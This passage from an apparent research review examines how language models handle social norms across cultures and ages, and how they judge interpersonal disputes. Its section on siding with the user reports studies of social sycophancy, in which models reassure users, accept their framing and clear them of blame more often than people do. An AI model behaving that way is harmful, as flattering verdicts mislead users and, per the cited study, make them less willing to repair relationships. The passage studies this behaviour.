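The choice of model affected the rate of bad advice far more than whether the prompt named a country. Naming one reduced Gemini's bad advice about norms between people but slightly increased Claude's. The rates for prompts without a country are hard to interpret, because a user who never mentions Egypt can't reasonably expect advice specific to Egypt. All three models gave bad advice less often for Western countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden than for China and South Korea. The rates also varied with the type of request and with whether the norm applied generally or only in a certain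 situation.

Cheng and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with people's, and they describe the results as a demonstration. Studies that made this comparison suggest that the true rates may be lower. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two LLM judges decided whether replies followed a country's documented norms. They agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time, and when they disagreed, the LLM judge was nearly always stricter. People accepted 59% of the replies, while the judges accepted about 49%. *CultureConverse* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to score longer conversations set in East and Southeast Asia. The model agreed with the human consensus 90% of the time and was also somewhat stricter than people.

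A strict judge may help find replies that a person should check. But if its strictness varies between countries, it could make a model look worse at Korean manners than at Swedish ones even when people would see no difference.

### Norms that a user only hints at

Users rarely say which norms they follow. Someone may mention that her father-in-law will decide about an operation, and later ask about treatment options without mentioning him. The model has to infer the norm from her earlier messages, as it does with the local norms of a group chat. It also must not assume that she follows every custom of her culture.

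*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 invented users from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds. The researchers randomly chose which of their culture's values each user held, and derived the user's norms from those values. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions is based on politeness and respect for authority. A user with both values follows the norm, a user with neither avoids it, and a user with only one is neutral.

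GPT-5.2 helped write 18 earlier conversations for each user, which showed these preferences without naming the user's background. The tested models then answered 52 real health questions for each user. For every norm the user followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how the answer should account for it, then checked whether the answer did. The table gives the share of recommendations that each of two tested models satisfied.

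| What the model received | GPT-5.2, norms followed | GPT-5.2, norms avoided | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms followed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations as well | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| The user's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

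GPT-5.2 satisfied nearly as many of the "avoid" recommendations when it saw only the question as when it also saw the earlier conversations. With those conversations, it scored eight times as high on avoiding a norm as on following one, but this is weak evidence that it respects users' wishes. A standard answer that never mentions the family's elders will suit someone who doesn't want them involved. Varadarajan and colleagues likewise attribute the high scores to a Western default rather than to sensitivity. The effect of the hints, measured as the difference between the first two rows, is only about 3 to 7 percentage points.

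Even when the models had the user's norms, they satisfied at most 27% of the "follow" recommendations, so missing the hints is only part of the problem. The models may have treated some norms as irrelevant to the question. The researchers chose questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to over 90% of the norms, but a doctor answering a question about a rash might reasonably leave out family decision-making.

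The scoring is also uncertain. On 50 hand-checked answers, GPT-5.2 agreed with the two annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 also wrote the recommendations and scored its own answers, which may have favoured it over the other models.

The models rarely satisfied the "follow" recommendations for any of the six cultures. They did better on "avoid" recommendations for Māori users than for Afghan ones. Varadarajan and colleagues speculate that Māori expressions are distinctive enough for models to detect.

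Users are more likely to get advice that fits their customs if they state those customs outright. Telling the models which norms users followed, rather than leaving them to infer the norms from earlier conversations, more than tripled GPT-5.2's success with those norms and raised Gemini's more than fivefold.

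## Age and generation

Age differences can lead people from the same country to disagree about whether a message is rude. On the Chinese messaging app WeChat, a teacher might write "You're doing a great job" to a student and add a smiling face. The teacher means it warmly, but the student may take the smile as sarcasm. Several studies have found that models lean towards younger people's views, although most of the models they tested are now old. Telling a model someone's age changes its answers, but often doesn't bring them closer to those of real people that age.

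### Age, cohort and period

Younger and older people can differ for three reasons. An age effect means that people change their views as they get older. A cohort effect means that people born at different times keep the views they grew up with. A period effect means that people of all ages in a society change their views.

The effects of age and generation are easy to confuse. *Aged to Perfection* (2025), a study of conversational English, found that older speakers' distinctive words included "hospital", "church" and "television". Hospitals probably come up more because health declines with age. Church may come up more because these speakers belong to a more religious generation, in which case today's teenagers won't talk about it more when they are 70. Recordings from a single period can't separate the two effects.

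The table shows invented ratings, from 0 to 9, of how acceptable it is to answer a text during a conversation.

| Survey | People aged 20 | People aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4 (born 1983) | 2 (born 1963) |
| 2023 | 6 (born 2003) | 4 (born 1983) |

Each survey alone shows only that 20-year-olds are 2 points more permissive than 40-year-olds. Together they show that both age groups have become 2 points more permissive. People born in 1983 gave the same average rating both times, which suggests that each generation keeps its view and that later generations are more permissive.

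However, the numbers would be the same if 20 years of ageing made everyone 2 points stricter while society became 2 points more permissive. A person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year, so even repeated surveys can't separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year without a further assumption.

Whether strictness comes from age or generation matters for models because they learn from text written over many years. A 2005 description of 60-year-olds as strict is still useful if they were strict because of their age, but it is out of date if they were strict because they were born in the 1940s.

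### A smile with opposite meanings

In *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm*, Shi (2026) asked 29 people to rate how well each of 20 emoji expressed joy, praise and sarcasm, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average ratings.

| Emoji and meaning | Aged 18–25 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Smile: joy | 2.05 | 4.63 |
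| Smile: praise | 1.90 | 4.13 |
| Smile: sarcasm | 4.29 | 1.25 |
| Yeah!: joy | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Yeah!: sarcasm | 1.48 | 1.75 |

The older and younger groups read the smile and a waving emoji called "Bye" in nearly opposite ways. They mostly agreed about "Yeah!", so older people don't read every emoji more literally. The older group rated their own knowledge of emoji higher (9.38 out of 10, against 8.43), which suggests they may not expect to be misunderstood.

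Only eight participants were over 40. The answers within each group were similar enough that chance is unlikely to explain a three-point gap on the smile, but eight people can't represent all older WeChat users. A single survey also can't separate the effects of age and cohort. A cohort effect seems more likely, because people learn the sarcastic smile from their peers and wouldn't forget it on turning 40.

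*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites research showing that age also influences how directly German speakers make requests.

### How norms changed between two surveys

The best evidence of change in a whole society comes from comparing surveys taken years apart. In 2025, Eriksson and colleagues compared their 2023–2024 survey of everyday norms with one from 2000–2003. The two surveys share 120 scenarios in 26 societies. Norms had become more permissive overall, but less permissive for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. In their later study of language models, they report that norms became more permissive in only 56% of the scenarios that had changed. A model that assumed everything had become more acceptable would often be wrong.

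The surveys had different respondents, so the comparison doesn't show whether individuals changed their minds or younger people replaced older ones. Some of the difference may also come from changes in the questionnaire or in who took part.

### Which age group models resemble

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, compared 11 models with 100 American annotators on 400 rules of thumb. The rules came from two Reddit forums, a collection of everyday stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. One was "It's rude to mislead people about your health." People and models estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, choosing one of five answers:

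- less than 1% (coded as 0)
- 5%–25% (1)
- 50% (2)
- 75%–90% (3)
- more than 90% (4)

The distance between a model and an age group on each rule is the difference between the model's answer and the group's most common answer. If two answers tie for most common, the researchers use the average of the two. For example, if annotators aged 18–29 most often choose 3 and those aged 50–69 are evenly split between 2 and 3, a model that answers 4 is |3 − 4| = 1 away from the younger group and |2.5 − 4| = 1.5 away from the older one. Averaging these distances over all 400 rules shows which group the model is closest to.

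Nine of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were closest to people aged 18–29. Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x22B were closest to people aged 30–39.

The annotators barely agreed with one another, scoring -0.032 on a measure that, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The score can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every rule, so it doesn't prove that the annotators had no shared view. But if they did disagree as much as the score suggests, the most common answer in a small group depends heavily on who was in it.

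This problem is worst for the oldest group, which had only 11 members. Each rule was rated by 50 of the 100 annotators, so only five or six people aged 50–69 rated a typical rule. Such random variation tends to make a group look further from every model. It doesn't easily explain why people aged 18–29 appeared closer to the models than those aged 30–39, though, because the younger group was smaller (26 people, compared with 38).

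The question was also about what other people think, so a model that matches young adults makes similar guesses about public opinion but may not share their own views of what is rude.

The annotators answered in 2019 and 2020, while the researchers ran the models in August 2024. If society had moved towards young people's views in the meantime, a model that described the norms of 2024 correctly would resemble the young adults of 2020, and this period effect would look like a preference for the young. All 11 models are also several generations old, so current models may give different results.

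Earlier research on values found a similar lean. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) asked six models, including GPT-3.5, 249 questions from the World Values Survey on 13 subjects, such as religion, migration and trust. They worded each question in eight ways and averaged the answers, because the wording changed the answer to more than half of the questions.

On most subjects, the models' answers were closer to those of younger people than older people in the United States and China, with exceptions such as happiness and well-being. The pattern was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria. The method ranks age groups by how close their answers are to a model's, so even the closest group can still be far from the model. On some questions, ChatGPT's answer was far from those of every age group.

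Liu and colleagues then told ChatGPT to answer as an American in a particular age range. This brought no improvement on eight of the 13 subjects. It did help with a question about getting news from the radio, where ChatGPT's answers correctly showed older people doing so more often. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it concerns values rather than manners.

### Politeness ratings by people of different ages

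*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) comes closer to everyday conversation. It uses 1,000 human ratings of how polite a statement would be in an email from a colleague and 1,000 of how offensive a statement would be as a Reddit comment. Ratings differed more by age than by gender or education.

People aged 50 and over differed from younger people in how polite they found ordinary office phrases, including requests for information, polite closings and hopeful remarks such as "look forward to seeing you tomorrow". Raters in their late teens and twenties gave the highest possible offensiveness score to a comment that called women's studies dumb. Most raters aged 50 and over gave it the lowest, although one gave it the highest.

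The researchers tested how well GPT-5.2 could estimate each age group's average judgment. In one version, they used a persona prompt, which told the model to answer as a person with the rater's age and other characteristics. The table gives the model's average error in percentage points.

| Task and prompt | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–49 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, no persona | 4.1 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
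| Politeness, persona | 3.6 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Offensiveness, no persona | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 |
| Offensiveness, persona | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |

GPT-5.2 made its largest errors about the oldest group on both tasks. The persona prompt slightly improved its estimates for the two younger groups but slightly worsened those for the oldest.

The result for politeness is less certain than the one for offensiveness because it rests on fewer ratings from older people. People aged 50 and over supplied about 46 of the 1,000 politeness ratings in the study's random samples. If 44% of their ratings counted as polite, as in the sample as a whole, that percentage has a standard error of about √(0.44 × 0.56 / 46) = 0.07, or 7 points. Chance could therefore explain much of an 11.5-point error. The oldest group supplied about 108 of the offensiveness ratings, which gives a standard error below 5 points, so an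 error of 28 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

Persona prompts were unreliable in other models too. Across all demographic groups in the study, they reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error on politeness from 12.0 to 6.6 points but raised its error on offensiveness from 37.7 to 41.4.

Models don't always do worse with older raters. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on ratings of irony and sarcasm, and its errors did not differ reliably between age groups. Older people's judgments may be harder to predict only for some kinds of remark.

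A small number of human ratings helped far more than a persona. Combining GPT-5.2's answers with 200 human ratings reduced the error on offensiveness for the oldest group to between 5 and 6 points. Choosing raters at random worked about as well as deliberately including more people from groups the model misjudged. A company with many older customers could therefore improve its estimates by asking a modest number of them.

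### What a stated age changes

Zheng, Lyu and Luo (2025), in *Irony in Emojis*, asked GPT-4o how likely it would be to use each of 82 emoji to express irony. Its ratings tended to be lower when the prompt described the user as older. This fits Shi's finding for the smile, but Zheng and colleagues had no human ratings by age to compare with GPT-4o's. Lowering every emoji's rating for older users would be correct for the smile but not for "Yeah!".

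When no age was stated, GPT-4o rated emoji as more ironic than people did, averaging 2.21 compared with 1.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.28. But they measure different things. The human score is the average irony rating of Chinese social media posts that contain the emoji. A kiss emoji, for example, appeared in 27 posts, of which 23 were rated 1, two were rated 2 and two were rated 3, so its score is 1.22. GPT-4o instead rated how well an emoji would suit someone who already wanted to be ironic. An emoji can be a good choice for irony even if most people use it sincerely, so the model's higher ratings aren't necessarily mistakes.

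*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people of different ages, though it uses photographs rather than conversation. Seventeen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, rated how pleasant 900 photographs were. When the prompt mentioned no age, the models' ratings had a typical correlation of 0.89 with people's average ratings. Sixteen of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average when told to answer as an older adult than when told to answer as a young adult.

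The researchers then tested whether the models' ratings differed by age on the same pictures as people's did. After they adjusted for how pleasant each picture was in general, the correlation between the age differences in the models' ratings and those in people's ranged from -0.03 to 0.09. Even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.60, because the human data are noisy.

The models even got the direction of the age difference wrong for 54 pictures that people found pleasant but that were labeled as sensitive content. They lowered their ratings by an average of 0.85 points for an older adult, while real older participants rated these pictures 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. The models' age differences correlated with each other's (0.43 on average) much more than with people's, so the models seem to share a stereotype of older people as gloomier. Only 41 of the 822 human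 raters were 60 or over, so the evidence about the oldest people is less precise.

A stated age also affects how models write dialogue. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, had five small models reply to someone in 100 invented situations, describing each speaker as young, middle-aged or old. In most of the models, the replies changed least when both speakers were middle-aged, which suggests that the models treat middle age as the default. This is compatible with the finding that models resemble younger people, because that finding concerns the opinions models expect people to hold, not how the models write.

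The replies usually changed most when an old speaker addressed a young one. In the three examples with the largest changes, all from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the old speaker became patronising and used words such as "honey", "kid" and "my dear". One of these speakers, a housing advocate, told a person who had just been evicted, "Look, kid, life throws curveballs."

Another model rated the quality of the replies, and for four of the five models the lowest-rated combination included an old speaker. Tan and Lee cite research from 1994 on older people who talk down to younger ones, so the models may be exaggerating a real pattern. Without replies from real older people to the same situations, it is unclear how much they exaggerate. Someone who uses a model to practise a difficult talk with an older relative could get replies based on an exaggerated stereotype.

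Age had much less influence when models had to choose between a local norm and a person's own preference. For example, in *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), someone who values honesty might ask whether to correct a coworker publicly in a culture that expects indirect feedback. The models allowed slightly more freedom when the people involved were young, but age shifted their choices by only about 1%, compared with 7.8% for country.

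This small effect may be reasonable, because the country where the situation took place was also the main influence on people's choices in a related five-country study. But a model's sensitivity to age depends on the task. GPT-4o's detection of violations in workplace exchanges varied much more with the speakers' ages.

### Estimating twenty years of change

A model could estimate today's norms accurately and still be wrong about how they have changed. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking four models to estimate average ratings both now and "twenty years ago, say, in year 2003". They then compared the changes in the models' estimates with the changes between the two surveys.

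The table shows the correlation between estimated and measured change, and how often the models correctly predicted whether a behaviour had become more or less acceptable. The researchers repeated the analysis without the 10 scenarios about headphones, because attitudes to headphones are known to have changed as portable music players spread.

| Model | Correlation, all scenarios | Correlation, no headphones | Right direction, all scenarios | Right direction, no headphones |
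|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.243 | -0.082 | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | -0.002 | -0.089 | 46% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.227 | 0.005 | 50% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.462 | 0.345 | 65% | 62% |
| Always predicting "more acceptable" | | | 56% | 51% |

Three of the models did worse than someone who always answered that a behaviour had become more acceptable. GPT-5's and Claude's answers seemed to reflect some knowledge of the past, but almost entirely because of the headphones item. Only Gemini did better, and it greatly underestimated the size of the changes. With the headphones item excluded, Gemini's estimates rose by only 0.08 points for each additional point of measured change.

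The same models rank present-day scenarios within a society very well, so they don't lack knowledge of norms in general. The difference may arise because people wrote a lot about headphones as they became common but seldom recorded how they felt about laughing in a library in 2003. The models may also be partly right, because the two survey samples differed and so measured some changes imperfectly. Even so, a model's estimate isn't a reliable guide to whether a remark would have shocked people at a dinner party 20 years ago.

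### Testing age in a real conversation

Shi's participants saw emoji without messages, and the people who rated emails and Reddit comments were not taking part in a conversation. In a real conversation, the ages of the speaker and the listener can matter. A student who knows a smiling emoji came from an older teacher may realise it was friendly, while the same emoji from a classmate might start an argument.

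None of these studies tests whether a model makes the same allowance. Researchers could show a real WeChat exchange to people in their twenties and sixties, tell some that the sender is young and others that the sender is old, and ask what the smile meant and whether it was rude. A model would then have to predict each group's answers for both the young and the old sender.

The test should also include the teacher's next message, which may clear up the misunderstanding. A model that judges the smile by itself would miss this. Asking the same people again ten years later would show whether the younger ones still read the smile as sarcasm in their thirties.

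## How much blame and reaction a breach deserves

People can agree that a remark was rude and still disagree about whether it calls for an apology, a quarrel or nothing. When someone in a dispute asks who was wrong, recent language models tend to blame that person less than human readers do. But when researchers ask models how onlookers will react to a breach, the models predict more gossip and confrontation than people do. These findings may not conflict, because the studies asked different questions and compared the models with different groups of people.

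### A forum that votes on who was wrong

Most of the evidence on disputes comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had made fun of a boyfriend for not knowing what the television show *Cake Boss* was. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) lists the five verdicts readers can give: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the post doesn't contain enough information. Readers also vote on each other's replies, and the verdict with the most support becomes the post's official label.

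The posts are useful because they describe real conflicts in detail and come with a human verdict. But a model that disagrees with the forum isn't necessarily wrong, because the readers hear only one side and don't know either party. Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *SOCIALGAZE*, also warn that the forum may mainly reflect the norms of young, English-speaking North Americans. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, cite an analysis which found that the forum clears posters disproportionately often, but note that other critics consider its users too harsh.

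### Lenient verdicts from recent models

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 of the forum's top-rated posts, leaving out contested cases. Readers had blamed the poster in 454 posts and cleared the poster in 393. The researchers told the models to be impartial and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The table shows how often the models' verdicts matched the forum's.

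| Model | Forum blamed the poster | Forum cleared the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% |
| Majority of the models, without ties | 64.0% | 90.1% |

The models' majority vote cleared 155 posters whom the forum had blamed, but blamed only 38 whom the forum had cleared. Gemini was the exception and disagreed with the forum about equally often in both directions. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen as earlier evidence that models are lenient.

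Some models became even more lenient when they read the posts in Chinese. Where the forum had blamed the poster, DeepSeek and Qwen did so over 20% less often in Chinese than in English, while Claude's verdicts hardly changed. DeepSeek had translated the posts and could have softened them, so the language itself may not be the cause. Translating the Chinese versions back into English and asking for new verdicts would help show whether DeepSeek had softened them.

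### Why an older model seemed too harsh

Vijjini and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. They used 1,500 posts from 2020 and 2021 on which over 70% of readers' verdicts agreed. Readers had blamed 15.9% of the narrators, but GPT-3.5 blamed 50.8%. In one post, a father who was vomiting blood was walking to hospital with his two small children when an old man asked him to push his wheelchair across the street. The father refused because his hands were full. Readers cleared him, but GPT-3.5 called his actions selfish.

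The mix of posts affects whether a model looks lenient or harsh. The majority vote in Li and colleagues' study blamed 64.0% of the posters the forum had blamed and 9.9% of those it had cleared. If it made errors at the same rates on Vijjini and colleagues' posts, it would blame

0.159 × 64.0% + 0.841 × 9.9% = 18.5%

of the narrators. That is slightly more than the forum's 15.9%, so the same group of models would look a little harsh. When most posters are innocent, even a low rate of wrongful blame adds up.

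This can't explain all of GPT-3.5's harshness. To blame 50.8% of narrators overall, it must have blamed at least 41% of those the forum had cleared. Vijjini and colleagues reduced the model's overall rate of blame to 24.0% with a method called SocialGaze, in which the model summarises the story and lists each side's relevant actions before giving a verdict. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its harshness is weak evidence about current models.

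The same study tested whether a narrator's gender affects the verdict. The researchers swapped the genders in about 300 conflicts between romantic partners, leaving the rest of each story unchanged. The table shows how often each model, using SocialGaze, blamed the narrator.

| Model | Male narrator | Female narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 34.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.6% | 28.3% |
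| GPT-3.5 | 27.9% | 20.2% |

All four models blamed men more often for the same behaviour, but the researchers didn't ask people to judge the swapped stories, so human readers might have shown some of the same bias. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight newer models, which were more likely to miss the poster's fault if the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend than if it mentioned a wife or girlfriend. Those posts weren't swapped versions of the same stories, so the conflicts may have differed too.

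The results on age are harder to interpret. Among 742 posts that gave the narrator's age, models tended to agree with the forum more when the narrator was older. But narrators over 30 also wrote longer accounts than those under 20 (409 words on average, against 383), which gave the models more information. Vijjini and colleagues changed the genders within a story but not the ages, so they can't tell whether the difference comes from a bias about age, a fuller account or a different kind of conflict.

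### Siding with the user

Cheng, Yu and colleagues explain models' leniency as social sycophancy, or protecting a user's face more than the situation warrants. They compared eight models' replies to requests for personal advice with replies written by people. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people. The models also accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for people.

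On the Reddit posts, GPT-4o cleared 52% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, but blamed only 5% of those the forum had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much harsher. It cleared only 18% of the first group, which gave it a low score for sycophancy, but it also blamed 47% of the second.

Asking for criticism had a similar drawback. It made models more willing to blame people but no better at telling who deserved it. The most effective instruction asked for direct advice "even if critical". When it was used wherever it helped, models cleared an average of 27% of blamed posters, down from 44%, but they blamed 42% of innocent posters, up from 25%. Overall accuracy fell from 66% to 65%.

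Some of this behaviour may come from training on human preferences. In three datasets of the kind developers use for this training, the replies people preferred contained more reassurance and more indirect language than those they rejected. The preferred replies weren't significantly more likely to accept the user's framing, so people's preferences may explain the models' soft tone better than they explain the models' tendency not to challenge a user's story.

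A more direct test of taking sides is to tell a model about the same conflict from each party's point of view. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts and counted how often a model cleared both parties. In one pair of accounts, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to take "a much-needed night" out with coworkers.

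DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of the conflicts when the researchers used its API, the connection that software developers use, but in only 43.0% when they used its chat website. ChatGPT-5.3, by contrast, cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often on its website than through its API.

These results don't depend on the forum's verdict being right, but the researchers allowed only two answers, "at fault" or "not at fault". A model that judged neither the mother nor the teenager to be at fault would have to answer "not at fault" for both, and would count as sycophantic even though its judgments were consistent. Adding the forum's "nobody is at fault" option would show how often this happens.

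Klem and Peters also measured how often the models reassured the user, softened criticism and accepted the user's framing. The table combines all four measures.

| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the websites that most people use than through their APIs. Hidden instructions to be warm and supportive may be the cause, although the study can't confirm this. Nearly all research on sycophancy uses APIs, so it may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users see. Reassurance and gentle criticism are often just good manners, so the combined percentages exaggerate how often a model took the wrong side.

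Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such replies affect the people who receive them. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot sided with them felt about 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot didn't, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments about imagined conflicts. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other chatbot's criticism, which may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice.

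### How the user tells the story

A model may side with users because of what it assumes they want. *Social Priors* (2026) describes research which found that sycophancy depends on a model's often unstated assumptions about the user, most commonly that they want validation. If so, a user who openly asks for reassurance should get a more favourable verdict.

In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models eight versions of each situation, all with the same facts. In some versions the user sounded confident, asked for reassurance or expressed distress, and in another the prompt told the model to judge independently. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more likely to side with the user, while the instruction to judge independently tended to make them less likely to do so.

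The researchers measured how easily such cues sway a model by calculating the share of version pairs in which its verdicts differ. Eight versions make 28 pairs. If a model sides with the user in two versions and not in the other six, its verdicts differ in 2 × 6 = 12 pairs, which gives a score of 12/28 = 0.43. A low score shows that a model is consistent but not necessarily fair, since a model that always sides with the user scores 0.

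Models can also be more likely to blame someone who claims to have done nothing wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe a post by someone who had questioned their girlfriend's choice of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The post ended by asking whether this was wrong, and three of four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator. Across 2,939 posts, adding such a defence slightly increased the share of narrators the models blamed, by 1.9 percentage points, whereas simply agreeing with users would have reduced it.

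The story's point of view affected the verdicts more than irrelevant details did. Changing or adding a detail such as the weather changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the story in the third person, so that the narrator was no longer the user, changed 27.3%. The models then blamed one side less often and more often said that both sides were at fault or that neither was, rather than simply turning against the narrator.

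Asking for a verdict had the largest effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. When they asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they sent only the story, that figure fell to 9.2%, 21.0% of replies gave no verdict, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice.

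Another model classified these free replies, which is difficult even for people. Two human annotators agreed on the exact verdict in 66.1% of the replies they checked, and on whether the narrator was at fault at all in 88.7%. The fall in blame is too large for such disagreements to explain easily. A model can therefore seem much more judgmental in a test that demands a verdict than it does to someone who just describes a quarrel.

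### Advice from a Danish radio panel

People with a problem often want to know what to do rather than who was wrong. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* compares models' advice with that of guests on *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio show in which a panel of usually three people discusses listeners' dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man says his wife Sandra rarely takes off her headphones, and their children often have to repeat themselves before she answers. Sandra says she can hear what is going on. He wonders whether to accept this or ask her to take the headphones off around other people.

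The researchers collected 3,023 dilemmas and gave them to the models without mentioning a test. Other models then broke each answer into separate suggestions, noted whether the speaker was for or against each one, and matched them with the panel's suggestions. The final score is the average of two measures:

- the number of matching suggestions on which the model and the panel take the same position, divided by the total number of suggestions from both
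- the share of matching suggestions on which they take the same position

Suppose a model makes six suggestions about Sandra's headphones and the panel makes eight. Four of the model's suggestions match the panel's, and the model and panel agree on three of those four. The first measure is 3 / (6 + 8) = 0.21 and the second is 3/4 = 0.75, so the score is 0.48.

The small model Mistral Small 3.2 scored highest, at 0.568. GPT-5 scored 0.521, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored lowest, at 0.484. These scores are better than they look because the highest possible average is 0.75 if each suggestion can match only one other. In that case, two identical answers score just 0.5 on the first measure. Long lists of suggestions also score lower on that measure, which may be why Mistral Small, whose answers were fairly short, did better than larger models.

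Agreement was highest on subjects such as sleep, noisy neighbours, shared homes, name changes and plant-based diets, and fairly even across the others. The study didn't measure how well a second panel would agree with the first, so it's hard to say how far the models fall short of people. The models also sometimes had less information than the panel. Annotators who checked 300 of the written dilemmas found that 47 left out something important from the broadcast.

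### Who should react to a breach

Sandra's husband can reasonably ask her to take off her headphones, but a stranger in a café who did the same would probably seem rude. The difference comes from metanorms, the norms about who should react to a breach and how. If a model can only identify Sandra's behaviour as impolite, it can't help her husband predict how their friends will react.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* tests models on metanorms with NormReact, a dataset containing 450 short descriptions of norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. The researchers asked 871 people how the violator and various onlookers would feel, and what the onlookers would do and should do. The possible actions were doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person verbally or physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating.

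People expected much less intervention from onlookers who weren't close to the violator.

| Onlooker | Does nothing | Confronts the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People also expected more gossip than they approved of, perhaps because gossip lets people tell others about a breach without risking a confrontation.

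The study compared these answers with those of six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, although the three commercial models and one open model did predict less intervention from strangers. The open models made the largest error, overestimating gossip for acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what onlookers should do, models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

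The models also mentioned shame and guilt less often than people did, and these emotions can lead to a gentler response. If a man insults his host at dinner, his sister may feel ashamed and apologise for him. A model that predicts she will feel only anger would probably not predict the apology. People mentioned shame or guilt in about 19% of their answers about how family and close friends would feel, and in about 9% of those about strangers. The models did so in 4% to 11% of their answers about close relationships and in almost none of the others.

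### Predicting whether anyone will react

The study also reduced the possible actions to two categories, penalising the violator or not, and scored the models' predictions with F1. In one passage, the paper gives average scores of 0.8 for predicting what close friends and family would do and 0.7 for acquaintances, but in another it gives 0.69 and 0.56. In both sets, the models did worse as the relationship became more distant, and the average for strangers was 0.48.

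Part of this decline may come from the scoring, because F1 tends to be lower when the outcome being predicted is rarer. The figures for doing nothing imply that people expect a penalty in at most 78% of cases involving close relationships and 40% of those involving strangers. Guessing by coin toss would therefore score at most about 0.61 for close relationships and 0.44 for strangers, and the models' average for strangers is barely higher.

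Models with similar F1 scores can also make different mistakes. Claude predicted 73% of the negative reactions from strangers, and 80% of its negative predictions were right. Llama 4 Scout predicted 96% of these reactions, but only 69% of its negative predictions were right. Someone worried about how a joke will be received would get more false alarms from Llama and more false reassurance from Claude.

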